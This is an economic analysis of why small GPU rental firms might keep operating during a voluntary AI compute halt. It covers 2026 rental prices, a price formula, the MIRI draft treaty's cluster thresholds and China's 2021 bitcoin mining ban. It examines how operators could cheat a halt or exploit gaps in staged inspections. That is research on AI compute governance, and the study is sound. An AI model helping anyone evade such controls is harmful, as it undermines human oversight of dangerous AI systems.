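# Economic incentives for small GPU providers to defy a voluntary AI halt

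## What a voluntary AI halt would ask of companies that rent out GPUs

Companies build and run AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Most of the leading AI developers rent the GPUs they use. Providers charge by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour, and range from Amazon and Microsoft to individuals with a single server.

A voluntary AI halt would be an agreement to stop some or all AI computing, which no law would require anyone to join. AI companies might want one in an emergency, such as losing control of a dangerous system. Nobody has tried one. If the largest sellers of capacity stopped, hundreds of smaller ones would have to decide whether to stop too, just as customers were running short of alternatives. An operator would defy the halt by continuing to rent out capacity that the halt covers, even if it had never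 agreed to stop. Its incentive to do so depends on what it can earn by running and what it still owes if it stops. That incentive could change if someone were willing to pay operators to stop or able to penalize those that kept running.

### Who owns the capacity

Large clouds are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that own very large amounts of AI computing capacity and have other profitable businesses. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, usually bought with borrowed money. Marketplace hosts are people or small firms that rent out their own GPUs through websites that match owners with customers.

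Researchers compare companies' AI chip holdings in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would supply the same computing power. On that measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The five rent out less than they own. Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, and Google uses part of its stock for its own models and for products such as search. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and re-rents it to its own customers. If Microsoft joined a halt, it could stop re-renting that capacity, but the neoclouds would still own the machines.

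The remaining 29% is only a loose upper limit on the combined share of neoclouds and marketplace hosts, because it also includes Chinese companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch classifies a "significant minority" of the world's capacity as "Other" and gives no separate share for neoclouds or marketplace hosts.

Neoclouds took in $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and more than $25 billion over the year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius are among the leaders, followed by many smaller new entrants and former cryptocurrency businesses. Gartner (2026) forecasts that neoclouds will hold 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has expected them to grow to more than a third of GPU demand. The two forecasts cover different quantities, and neither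 measures how much capacity small firms hold today.

Estimates of the number of neoclouds vary, mostly because sources disagree on what to count. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts the number above 100, with ten to 15 at meaningful scale in the United States. Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* also gives more than 100, with only about ten gaining serious ground. The highest count is in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a rating of GPU clouds that tracked 209 providers, up from 124 a year earlier. That count is too high for neoclouds alone because it includes large clouds, brokers and aggregators, as Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* explains.

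For anyone organizing a halt, how the market is divided among providers matters more than how many providers there are. SemiAnalysis rated 84 of the 209 providers on its list and estimates that those 84 hold 95% of the market by volume. An organizer who signed up all 84 would have nearly the whole market but would still need to find the other 125 firms, which share the last 5%. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) gives a figure of 696 neocloud facilities this year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* counts a marketplace such as Runpod as one entry, regardless of how many owners supply its GPUs.

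### How they sell it, and what switching off saves

An owner can sell GPU-hours in advance, under a contract lasting months or years. Many such contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. An owner can also sell on demand, by the hour at a posted price, with no commitment on either side. The owner can sell the remaining capacity cheaply as spot capacity, on condition that it can take the machine back at short notice.

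If a halt made capacity scarce, on-demand and spot prices could jump within days, while contract prices wouldn't change until the contracts ended. A marketplace host selling by the hour would therefore quickly have a stronger incentive to keep selling. A neocloud with all its capacity under contract would gain little from the shortage, but it would have to break those contracts to stop. The contracts may be with very few customers. McKinsey notes that some neoclouds get more than half their revenue from one or two.

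An operator that switches off a GPU saves its running cost, mainly electricity, but still owes loan payments and rent. McKinsey analyzed the finances of one B200, an Nvidia GPU newer than the H100, in an American data center over five years. Of every $100 the GPU earns, about $38 goes to operating it, $54 covers depreciation (the purchase price spread over the chip's working life) and $8 is profit. An owner who switches it off gives up the $100 and saves at most $38, probably less, since that figure presumably includes some rent and wages.

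On those averages, about eight months of idleness would cancel the profit from all five years. McKinsey's example also assumes the owner has no debt. Most neoclouds have a lot of it, and interest payments would erase their profit sooner.

A fall in rental prices does not by itself lead owners to switch off their GPUs, because once they have bought a chip, they do better running it than leaving it idle at any price above the running cost. In McKinsey's example, the rental price could fall by about 60% before the owner would do better to shut the chip down.

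### Versions of a halt

Proposals for a halt differ in what they would stop. Some cover only training, the stage at which a developer builds a model, and not inference, the running of finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such halt, a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would enforce it by law, through export controls, chip registries and identity checks on buyers, but a group of companies could agree to the same limit voluntarily.

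Other proposed halts would stop work on particular models. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a test finds any, the developer pauses, other developers pause related research, and work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are met.

The widest version of a halt stops all AI computing, including inference. The case for this arises when a dangerous model already exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that controls on training are no longer enough once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running.

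A halt on all AI work would cost GPU rental companies the most, but it would be the easiest to understand, because they would either switch the machines off or rent them for something other than AI. A training-only halt would cost them less, since they could keep their inference customers, but they would have to know which customers are training models. Many neoclouds rent out bare machines and leave the software to the customer, so they may not know.

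Halts also differ in who stops. In a supply-side halt, GPU owners withdraw capacity while customers still want it. The price of the remaining capacity should rise, giving small providers a financial incentive to defy the halt. In a demand-side halt, AI developers stop using capacity that owners still offer, and the price should fall. Small providers that have lost customers then need new ones to pay their bills, and may not vet them carefully.

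The effect of a demand-side halt on GPU demand depends on who takes part. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. If only those labs stopped, most of the demand would presumably remain. The capacity they released would mostly belong to large clouds, because OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A small neocloud would then compete with large clouds trying to rent out their spare machines, unless those clouds had agreed to keep the machines idle.

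### The appeals of 2026

The calls to slow AI down that became common in 2026 were directed at developers and governments. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to stop now, a point that The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stresses. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which contains no request to GPU owners.

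Anthropic floated a coordinated pause in June. Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wanted advanced labs to be able to verify that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes duties for "frontier developers", such as testing models, publishing the results and hiring independent evaluators. OpenAI's pause in September concerned its own models, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei addressed his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to fellow developers and governments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed, which also happens inside labs.

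The year's official interventions each involved a single company and models the authorities could name. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns about what it could do.

There are decent reasons to focus on the labs. Only a few train the most advanced models, and it is easier to ask five companies to halt than two hundred. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the labs think none of them can slow down alone, which an agreement among them would address. But if the halt ever has to cover the GPUs themselves, small providers would first hear the request during the emergency, with no agreed terms for what they should stop or who would cover their bills.

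An agreement among the large clouds would have its own legal problem, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from jointly withholding capacity and so pushing up its price. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust among the obstacles to coordinating a slowdown.

### A draft treaty that would bind small clusters

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, does cover small owners, but it would be compulsory. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, and each member state would have 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Nearly every neocloud would exceed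 that threshold, but a marketplace host with a single server of eight H100s would not. Newer chips count for more. Epoch rates one Google TPUv7 chip at about 2.3 H100s, so seven of them would exceed the threshold.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing 16. One is training time. The draft requires approval for any training run above 10²² operations and bans any above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s, working at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A cluster of that size is therefore too slow to be much use for prohibited training, and Scher and colleagues think that what it can do in a realistic time poses minimal risk, provided the treaty's separate ban on certain AI research holds. They also want to leave hobbyists alone, and very few hobbyists own this much hardware.

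The last reason is that smaller data centers are harder to find. Finding one with 100,000 chips is easy, they write, and finding one with 10,000 is probably not much harder. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They already consider a threshold of 16 chips challenging to enforce, and concede that it might have to drop to eight.

Owners would keep title to their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. The state might move smaller sets of chips into a bigger facility, but their owners would continue to use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this onerous because cloud customers already work that way. Monitored chips could still do non-AI work or run older AI models, but a set must be powered off if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing. Sets below the threshold could stay outside the system so long as nobody combined them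 into larger clusters or used them for banned training.

The draft contains little about compensation, and its article on chips does not promise payment. Scher and colleagues remark in their notes that the United States could act under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays for it. It is doubtful that this would help a neocloud. An American court would probably not consider it a seizure if a firm kept its GPUs and lost only its most lucrative customers, and the firm's lenders would still expect the same repayments.

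The notes also discuss doing all this in stages. In their example, states would bring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under control in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, then move on to smaller ones. This order is meant to match the pace at which intelligence services can find the sites, but its acknowledged drawback is that states would have more opportunity to hide chips. The same example appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the book whose argument the treaty is meant to serve.

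I would add a commercial drawback, if that were the place for it.

 

If inspectors start with the largest sites, small operators keep running after the large ones are under control. On day 40, a neocloud with 5,000 H100s would still be running unsupervised, even though inspectors would have reached every site with more than 10,000. The neocloud gains little if the big sites keep running older models, because little capacity leaves the market. It gains more if inspectors have the big sites powered off, because small firms then have the remaining customers to themselves for weeks. A voluntary halt that began with the largest clouds would follow the same sequence, but with no deadline for reaching the small firms.

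Scher and colleagues considered and rejected asking owners to submit their chips voluntarily, because "some actors will inevitably refuse to participate" and even willing owners would not trust one another. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes inducements for holdouts, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters, and penalties, such as trade restrictions and a cut-off from new chips. The team recognizes that firms outside the agreement could undercut those inside it. These tools work on governments, but a host with eight GPUs does not need new chips to get through a halt of a few months and has no foreign trade to lose.

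### Four kinds of defiance

Some operators would never join the halt, so they would break no promise by carrying on. They might ignore the invitation or never receive one. Organizers might not know about some of them, since SemiAnalysis's tally grew by 85 providers in about a year, though part of that growth may be better tracking.

An operator that openly refuses the request to halt has considered it. The operator may think the danger is exaggerated, or that it cannot miss a loan payment. Organizers at least know that the firm has refused, and they can ask what would change its mind.

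An operator can also join the halt and cheat, collecting any benefits of membership while it keeps renting out GPUs. Paying operators to stop makes cheating more attractive, so whoever pays also has to check that the machines are off. A firm that publicly refuses to join loses some goodwill, so one that expects no inspection may well prefer to sign and cheat.

An operator may also break a halt unknowingly, by renting GPUs to a customer without knowing what they will be used for. This would be rare under a halt on all AI computing if operators switched everything off, but could be common under a training-only halt, which would allow an operator to serve some customers and not others. Resale makes the use even harder to know, since a neocloud whose capacity Microsoft re-rents may never deal with the final user. Paying such an operator to comply would achieve nothing, because it already believes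 it is complying. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require sellers to check who their customers are.

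## The 2026 GPU shortage: how rental prices respond when capacity is withdrawn

A small operator's gain from defying a halt depends mainly on the price it can charge while other owners' machines are off. Prices during the 2026 GPU shortage give some idea of how scarcity affects that price, although the shortage arose because demand outgrew supply, whereas a halt would remove supply.

### The price record

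The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most observers had expected prices to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and the spread of openly available models. Supply also tightened, because memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

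The B200's rental price rose faster, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later (Tunguz, 2026). These prices come from an index published by Ornn, a startup that brokers short-term GPU rentals. Some of the rise was a rebound, because Ornn's B200 and H100 prices had dropped about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the data. If $2.31 was near the bottom of that dip, the B200 cost about $3 in January and had risen by about 65% by mid-April.

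Prices kept climbing after that, but it is unclear by how much. The Russian report has the H200 up 143% between January and October, the B200 up 111% and the H100 up 54%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160%, 120% and 35% respectively, also from Ornn's data. In that article, 143% is the largest gap between actual rents and rents that decline steadily over a chip's six-year life, so the Russian report may have confused the two comparisons.

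Rental price trends were mixed by late November. Ornn's B200 price had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. But Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out a large stock of GPUs, cut its Blackwell prices by as much as 35%, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in Waters's *The Pump Before the Dump* (2026). Prices on multi-year contracts had also fallen sharply, according to *周末鬼故事多一则？*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

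### Why the indexes differ

A GPU-hour has no single price, and most deals are private, as Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* notes. Each index covers a different part of the market.

For its one-year contract index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and takes the middle half of the prices they report. That range rose from $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 to $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026. The headline figures are the midpoints of these ranges. The firm prefers contract prices because customers rent most capacity for six months or longer.

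SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite, which combines prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces with the contract survey and gives large clouds more weight. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 composite between $2.80 and $2.84 in every month from October to March, so the composite alone would not have revealed the shortage.

Posted on-demand prices respond slowly because providers leave them alone for months and change them only when too many machines are empty or all of them are full. In a shortage, the machines therefore run out before the price changes. On-demand H100s cost between $2.20 and $3.00 through January, and SemiAnalysis lists them as sold out from February. The composite's software also rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, so it might discard the most important prices in the first hours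 of a halt.

Other indexes avoid list prices. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* that Ornn and its partner, the exchange operator ICE, describe Ornn's index as the first built exclusively from completed transactions. Completed rentals tend to be cheaper than advertised ones. In mid-October, one index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, though EconoTimes warns in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) that the samples are not directly comparable.

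Customers who commit for longer usually pay less, because they spare the owner the risk of an idle machine and often pay part of the bill in advance. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists a median H100 price of $3.26 for reserved capacity in early November, against $3.92 on demand. The gap was much wider for the B300, at $5.02 against $9.32. The discount can disappear when buyers are worried enough about future capacity. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure capacity for later.

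Posted prices make the B200's spring surge look less certain. *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), from the early-stage price-tracking site GPU Markets, shows B200 prices falling from $6.66 to $5.88 between mid-March and mid-April, much of the period in which Ornn's index doubled. The site attributes the fall to customers moving from the open market into contracts. Both series could be accurate, since GPU Markets tracks asking prices and Ornn tracks completed deals, but prices may not have doubled across the whole market.

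The latest figures differ just as much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B300 at $10.85 in late November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a price of $7.19, based on an index from Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks more than 200 data center companies.

| Price per GPU-hour | Date (2026) | H100 | B200 | B300 |
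|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 16 October | $2.74 | – | – |
| Median posted on-demand price (Sarı) | early November | $3.92 | $7.99 | $9.32 |
| Liquid Compute index (The Business Times) | November | – | – | $7.19 |
| Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 28 November | $2.95 | $9.52 | $10.85 |
| Ornn index (中财网) | early December | – | $8.92 | – |

### How much capacity was idle

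Very little GPU capacity was spare in the spring of 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a modest order, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. If the large clouds had stopped renting out GPUs in March, their customers would have found no idle machines elsewhere and would have had to outbid existing users. A neocloud that defied the halt could therefore have raised its prices, but it could hardly have sold more GPU-hours.

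A rented GPU may still be idle, though. Customers who managed to get on-demand machines held on to them, and some sublet parts of their clusters. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes startups quietly subletting capacity later in the year. One of them took in tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business and still had capacity to resell, according to 聯合新聞網. A provider's inventory would not show any of this spare capacity.

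By November, somewhat more GPU capacity was also openly available. Sarı could confirm availability for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These are percentages of catalog entries, not machines, and the stock status of many listings is unknown.

### A formula for the price after a halt

Four quantities determine how a halt would change the rental price in a simple model of supply and demand:

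- *s* is the share of rental capacity that owners withdraw.
- *d* is the share of demand that disappears because customers stop, whatever the price.
- *e* is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%.
- *h* is the elasticity of the remaining supply, roughly the percentage by which the owners still operating offer more GPU-hours when the price rises by 1%.

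Suppose that at a price *P* customers want *A* × *P*^(−*e*) GPU-hours and owners offer *B* × *P*^*h*, where *A* and *B* are constants for the size of the market. Before the halt, the price settles where the two are equal. The halt multiplies demand by (1 − *d*) and supply by (1 − *s*), so the new price has to satisfy

(1 − *d*) × *A* × *P*^(−*e*) = (1 − *s*) × *B* × *P*^*h*.

Dividing this by the same equation for the old price gives

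**new price ÷ old price = ((1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *s*))^(1/(*e* + *h*))**.

In this example, owners withdraw 60% of rental capacity during a halt, so *s* = 0.6. That share is illustrative because the large clouds' share of the rental market is uncertain. The table starts from the late-November H100 price of $2.95.

| *e* + *h* | Only owners stop (*d* = 0) | H100 price | Developers stop too (*d* = 0.7) | H100 price |
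|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 6.25 | $18.44 | × 0.56 | $1.66 |
| 1 | × 2.5 | $7.38 | × 0.75 | $2.21 |
| 2 | × 1.58 | $4.66 | × 0.87 | $2.55 |

The elasticities determine the size of the price change, but not its direction. The price rises if *s* is larger than *d*, as in a supply-side halt, and falls if *d* is larger, as in a demand-side halt. An operator that defies a supply-side halt can therefore rent its GPUs at a higher price, much as bitcoin miners elsewhere earned more after China banned mining in 2021.

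Small providers gain most from staying out of a halt if organizers sign up the large clouds first, without their customers. A cloud that turns away paying customers removes supply but leaves demand in the market, which raises the price other operators can charge. A company that shuts down machines it was using for its own models removes both, so it has little effect on that price.

### What evidence there is on the elasticities

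A halt by owners alone multiplies the price by more than six if *e* + *h* is 0.5, but by only 1.58 if it is 2. None of the 2026 data measures *e* + *h* directly, but several observations suggest that it would be low at first, probably below 1.

SemiAnalysis calls the force behind GPU demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm sells research on the GPU market and says it uses these tools heavily, and many customers presumably get a lower return. But buyers' behavior fits the claim. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents had risen by 20–70% in a year, and that growing companies responded by signing three-year contracts and buying their own chips. They were trying to secure supply, which they would have had less reason to do if they could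 easily manage with less.

The formula also gives the demand growth needed to explain the spring surge, when Ornn's B200 price rose by a factor of 2.14 in six weeks. If *e* + *h* were 1, demand would have had to more than double relative to supply. At 0.5, an increase of 46% would have been enough, and at 0.25, 21%. Demand was growing fast, and Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in a single quarter, but a doubling of the whole market's demand in six weeks seems unlikely. This suggests that *e* + *h* is below 1, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one index that was recovering from a dip.

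Token prices provide more evidence. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. When tokens became cheaper, usage soared but growth in spending slowed sharply, according to the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網 goes further and describes total spending as stagnant, partly because consumption had not kept pace with falling prices. If the elasticity of demand for tokens were above 1, cheaper tokens should have increased spending, especially while more businesses were adopting AI.

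Token demand is only a rough proxy for GPU demand. Some tokens became cheaper because customers switched to smaller models that need fewer GPU-hours. But GPU rent is only part of the cost of an AI service, so if rents double, token prices should rise by a smaller proportion. GPU demand could therefore be even less elastic than token demand, at least until customers have time to switch models.

Supply seems to respond just as little to price over a few weeks. In March, customers already had to wait until June or July for new Blackwell clusters, so a halt of a month or two would probably end before many extra machines arrived in response to high prices. Subletting and old gaming cards would add some capacity. They are poor substitutes for a large cluster when training a model, but they can be adequate for running a small one.

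### Why a price fall would not switch operators off

An operator keeps selling as long as the rent exceeds its running cost, even if it can no longer repay what it borrowed. A demand-side halt therefore might not enforce itself, because small operators would not necessarily close even if rents collapsed.

Running a GPU costs little compared with its rent. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, Nvidia's rack-scale version of the B300, or about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each GPU uses about 21 cents of electricity an hour, about 3% of the B300's hourly rent of $7.19 in November.

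Some owners of old GPUs already rent them out for little more than the cost of electricity. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, for as little as 3.9 cents an hour. The card is rated at 350 watts, so running it at full power would cost 3.5 cents an hour at an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is the cheapest of many listings, and hosts have other costs besides electricity.

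The nearest thing to a demand-side halt happened in Asia in November, when the US government tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips. Neoclouds in the region that had counted on Chinese customers suddenly had spare capacity. The Business Times reports that they responded by trying to sell it to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute. The B300 price on his index fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19, still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Jain's company is building an exchange for GPU capacity, so he has an interest in describing an active market. Nobody has published how much demand the new rules removed.

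Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a large owner reacting in much the same way. When Anthropic returned chips it had rented from SpaceX, SpaceX lowered its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11.

### How far prices could fall

According to one argument about AI slowdowns, rental prices could fall to 20–30% of the level that repays the investment before data centers start to go idle. The premise is that running a data center over its lifetime adds only 10–20% to the cost of building it, so almost all of the expense is sunk by the time it opens.

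McKinsey's accounts for a single B200 make that premise look too optimistic. They show $38 of operating costs for every $54 of depreciation, so operation adds about 70% to the purchase cost. Together these come to $92 of every $100 the GPU earns in that example, which is the level needed to repay the investment. If switching off saved the whole $38, owners would do so once rental prices fell below 41% of that level. The floor could quite plausibly lie between 20% and 30% instead, which would mean that switching off saves only $18 to $28 and the rest of the $38 goes on rent and wages that the owner has to pay anyway.

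Counting only electricity gives a lower floor. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* lists new eight-GPU B300 servers advertised at about $68,000 per GPU. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.55 an hour. Adding 21 cents for power brings the repayment level to $1.76, of which power is 12%. Interest, building costs and idle hours would raise the repayment level and lower that percentage. The 20–30% range therefore remains a middle estimate, but the true figure depends on which costs an operator can stop paying when it shuts down.

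The exact percentage hardly matters for a halt in the late-2026 market, because rents are far above the repayment level. At early December prices, a cloud provider could recover the cost of its B200s in about nine months, according to 中财网. For the B300, 20–30% of the repayment level is between 35 and 53 cents an hour, and the rent would have to fall by more than 92% from $7.19 to reach that range. If no owners withdrew, demand would have to fall by more than 92% to cause that drop with *e* + *h* at 1, and by about three-quarters with *e* + *h* at 0.5.

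Many operators would go bankrupt long before that point. Their GPUs would not necessarily shut down, because a lender that repossesses a working cluster has the same reason to rent it out. A new owner that paid little for the machines could even profit at rents that bankrupted the old one.

### Where the formula breaks down

Fixed-price contracts would make the first price jump larger than the formula implies. If a halt removes 60 of a market's 100 GPUs and 30 of the remaining 40 are under contract, the customers of the 60 missing machines have to compete for the other ten. With *e* equal to 1 and *h* equal to zero, the price of those ten rises by a factor of 7 instead of 2.5.

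Resale would bring the price back toward what the formula predicts. If customers could freely sublet the 30 contracted GPUs, all 40 would be on the market and the price would again rise by a factor of 2.5. Those customers would still pay the old contract price and keep the difference. They would then have a strong reason to hold the neocloud to its contracts, so an organizer who persuaded the neocloud to halt would still have to deal with its customers.

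Resale weakens a demand-side halt as well. A developer that stops work can recover some of what it owes under a take-or-pay contract by subletting the machines, but the GPUs then keep running for someone else. The formula would include that developer's whole use in *d*, even though the developer has only become another seller. A pledge by developers to stop would need to include a promise not to sublet.

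A price cap could remove much of the reward for defiance. A voluntary agreement cannot impose one on firms that refuse to join, although a marketplace website could cap the prices its hosts charge. Even under a cap, operators could benefit from scarcity by setting stricter contract terms. During the spring shortage, neoclouds demanded larger prepayments and longer commitments, and chose start dates that suited them. For an indebted firm, a large prepayment may be worth more than a higher hourly rate.

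The model also treats all GPU-hours as one product, but in the last week of November the H200's price rose by 14.7% and the H100's by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes it as an open question whether computing capacity is interchangeable enough to support a futures market. A halt that removed mostly Blackwell clusters could sharply raise Blackwell prices but do much less for a host with old gaming cards. The formula also assumes constant elasticities, which is doubtful when 60% of supply disappears at once.

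Finally, some customers would stop without joining any agreement. An emergency serious enough to make Amazon or Microsoft turn away revenue would also frighten other companies, and some would pause AI work out of conscience or fear of later blame. If this cut demand by 30% while owners withdrew 60% of capacity, the price would rise by 75% instead of 150%, taking *e* + *h* as 1. But other customers might rush to rent whatever they could before more providers closed, much as customers held on to their on-demand machines in the spring. The net effect would depend on how many customers believed the danger was real.

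## China's 2021 bitcoin mining ban: what the machines left running earned

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and they earn bitcoins when a guess is right. In 2021 China, then the largest mining country, ordered its miners to stop. About half of the world's bitcoin computing power shut down within six weeks, while miners elsewhere kept running. Bitcoin's records are public, so analysts could measure what the remaining miners gained.

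### How the ban took effect

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, as Fortune (2021) reported. Provincial governments did most of the enforcement. Inner Mongolia banned mining that month. In Xinjiang, officials had until 2 p.m. on 9 June to close the mines in one industrial park, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021).

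Many miners expected more leniency in Sichuan, where they used hydropower instead of coal (Caixin, *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown*, 2021). But the province ordered 26 mines to close, and power companies reportedly cut the electricity at midnight on 20 June. A former miner told AFP that inspectors then visited to check that operators had removed the machines (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

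The network's total computing power is called its hashrate, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. The hashrate reached its low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Analysts infer the hashrate from how quickly miners solve puzzles, which depends partly on luck, so averages over several days are more reliable. The seven-day average fell by 63%, from 190 EH/s in May to 69 EH/s in June, according to Hashrate Index's *Quarter 3 Report* (2021). Blockchain.com's estimates, which Feng cites in *Bitcoin mining bounces back to level before China crackdown*, show a 53% drop. Miners outside China may account for some of the decline, because the bitcoin price was also falling.

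### Why fewer machines meant higher pay

Each solved puzzle adds a block of transactions to bitcoin's ledger. In 2021, the miner who solved it received 6.25 new bitcoins plus the users' transaction fees. About every two weeks, the software resets the puzzle's difficulty to bring the pace back to one block every ten minutes, or about 900 new bitcoins a day, however many machines are running.

Suppose 100 identical machines share the 900 bitcoins, each earning nine a day, and half of them shut down. The other 50 still earn nine each at first, because the puzzle is as hard as before and the network finds only half as many blocks. Once the difficulty has halved, the network finds blocks at its original rate again, and the 50 machines earn 18 each.

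The delay was visible in June 2021, when blocks took 12.6 minutes on average and miners as a group earned 23% fewer bitcoins than in May. On 3 July the software cut the difficulty by 28%, its largest reduction ever, and daily pay per unit of computing immediately rose by 32%, according to Harper and Vera's *2021 Year-End Report*.

In the price formula for GPU rents, bitcoin mining has a demand elasticity *e* of exactly 1, because the network pays out a fixed number of bitcoins. The amount of computing multiplied by the pay per unit is therefore constant. If no other miner can switch on extra machines, *h* is zero and *e* + *h* equals 1. Withdrawing half the machines should then double what each remaining machine earns.

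### What the remaining miners earned

The actual increase was a little smaller. Pay per unit of computing, measured in bitcoin, rose by 70% between its trough in June and its peak in July, according to Hashrate Index. Harper and Vera similarly report that one EH/s earned five or six bitcoins a day before the ban and nine or ten just after it.

Pay rose by 70% rather than doubling mostly for two reasons. The difficulty fell by only 45% in total, because some computing power had already returned by the time the software fully adjusted. That alone would raise pay by 82%. Transaction fees also shrank, from about 11% of miners' rewards in the second quarter to 2% in the third, which would lower pay by about 9%. Together, these changes would raise pay by 65%, close to the rise Hashrate Index recorded.

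The largest listed North American miners produced 79% more bitcoin in the third quarter than in the second. Worldwide production rose by only 4.5%, so these companies were mostly taking a larger share of nearly the same total. The ban accounts for only part of their increase, because they were also installing new machines. Production nearly tripled at Hive and rose 38% at Bitfarms.

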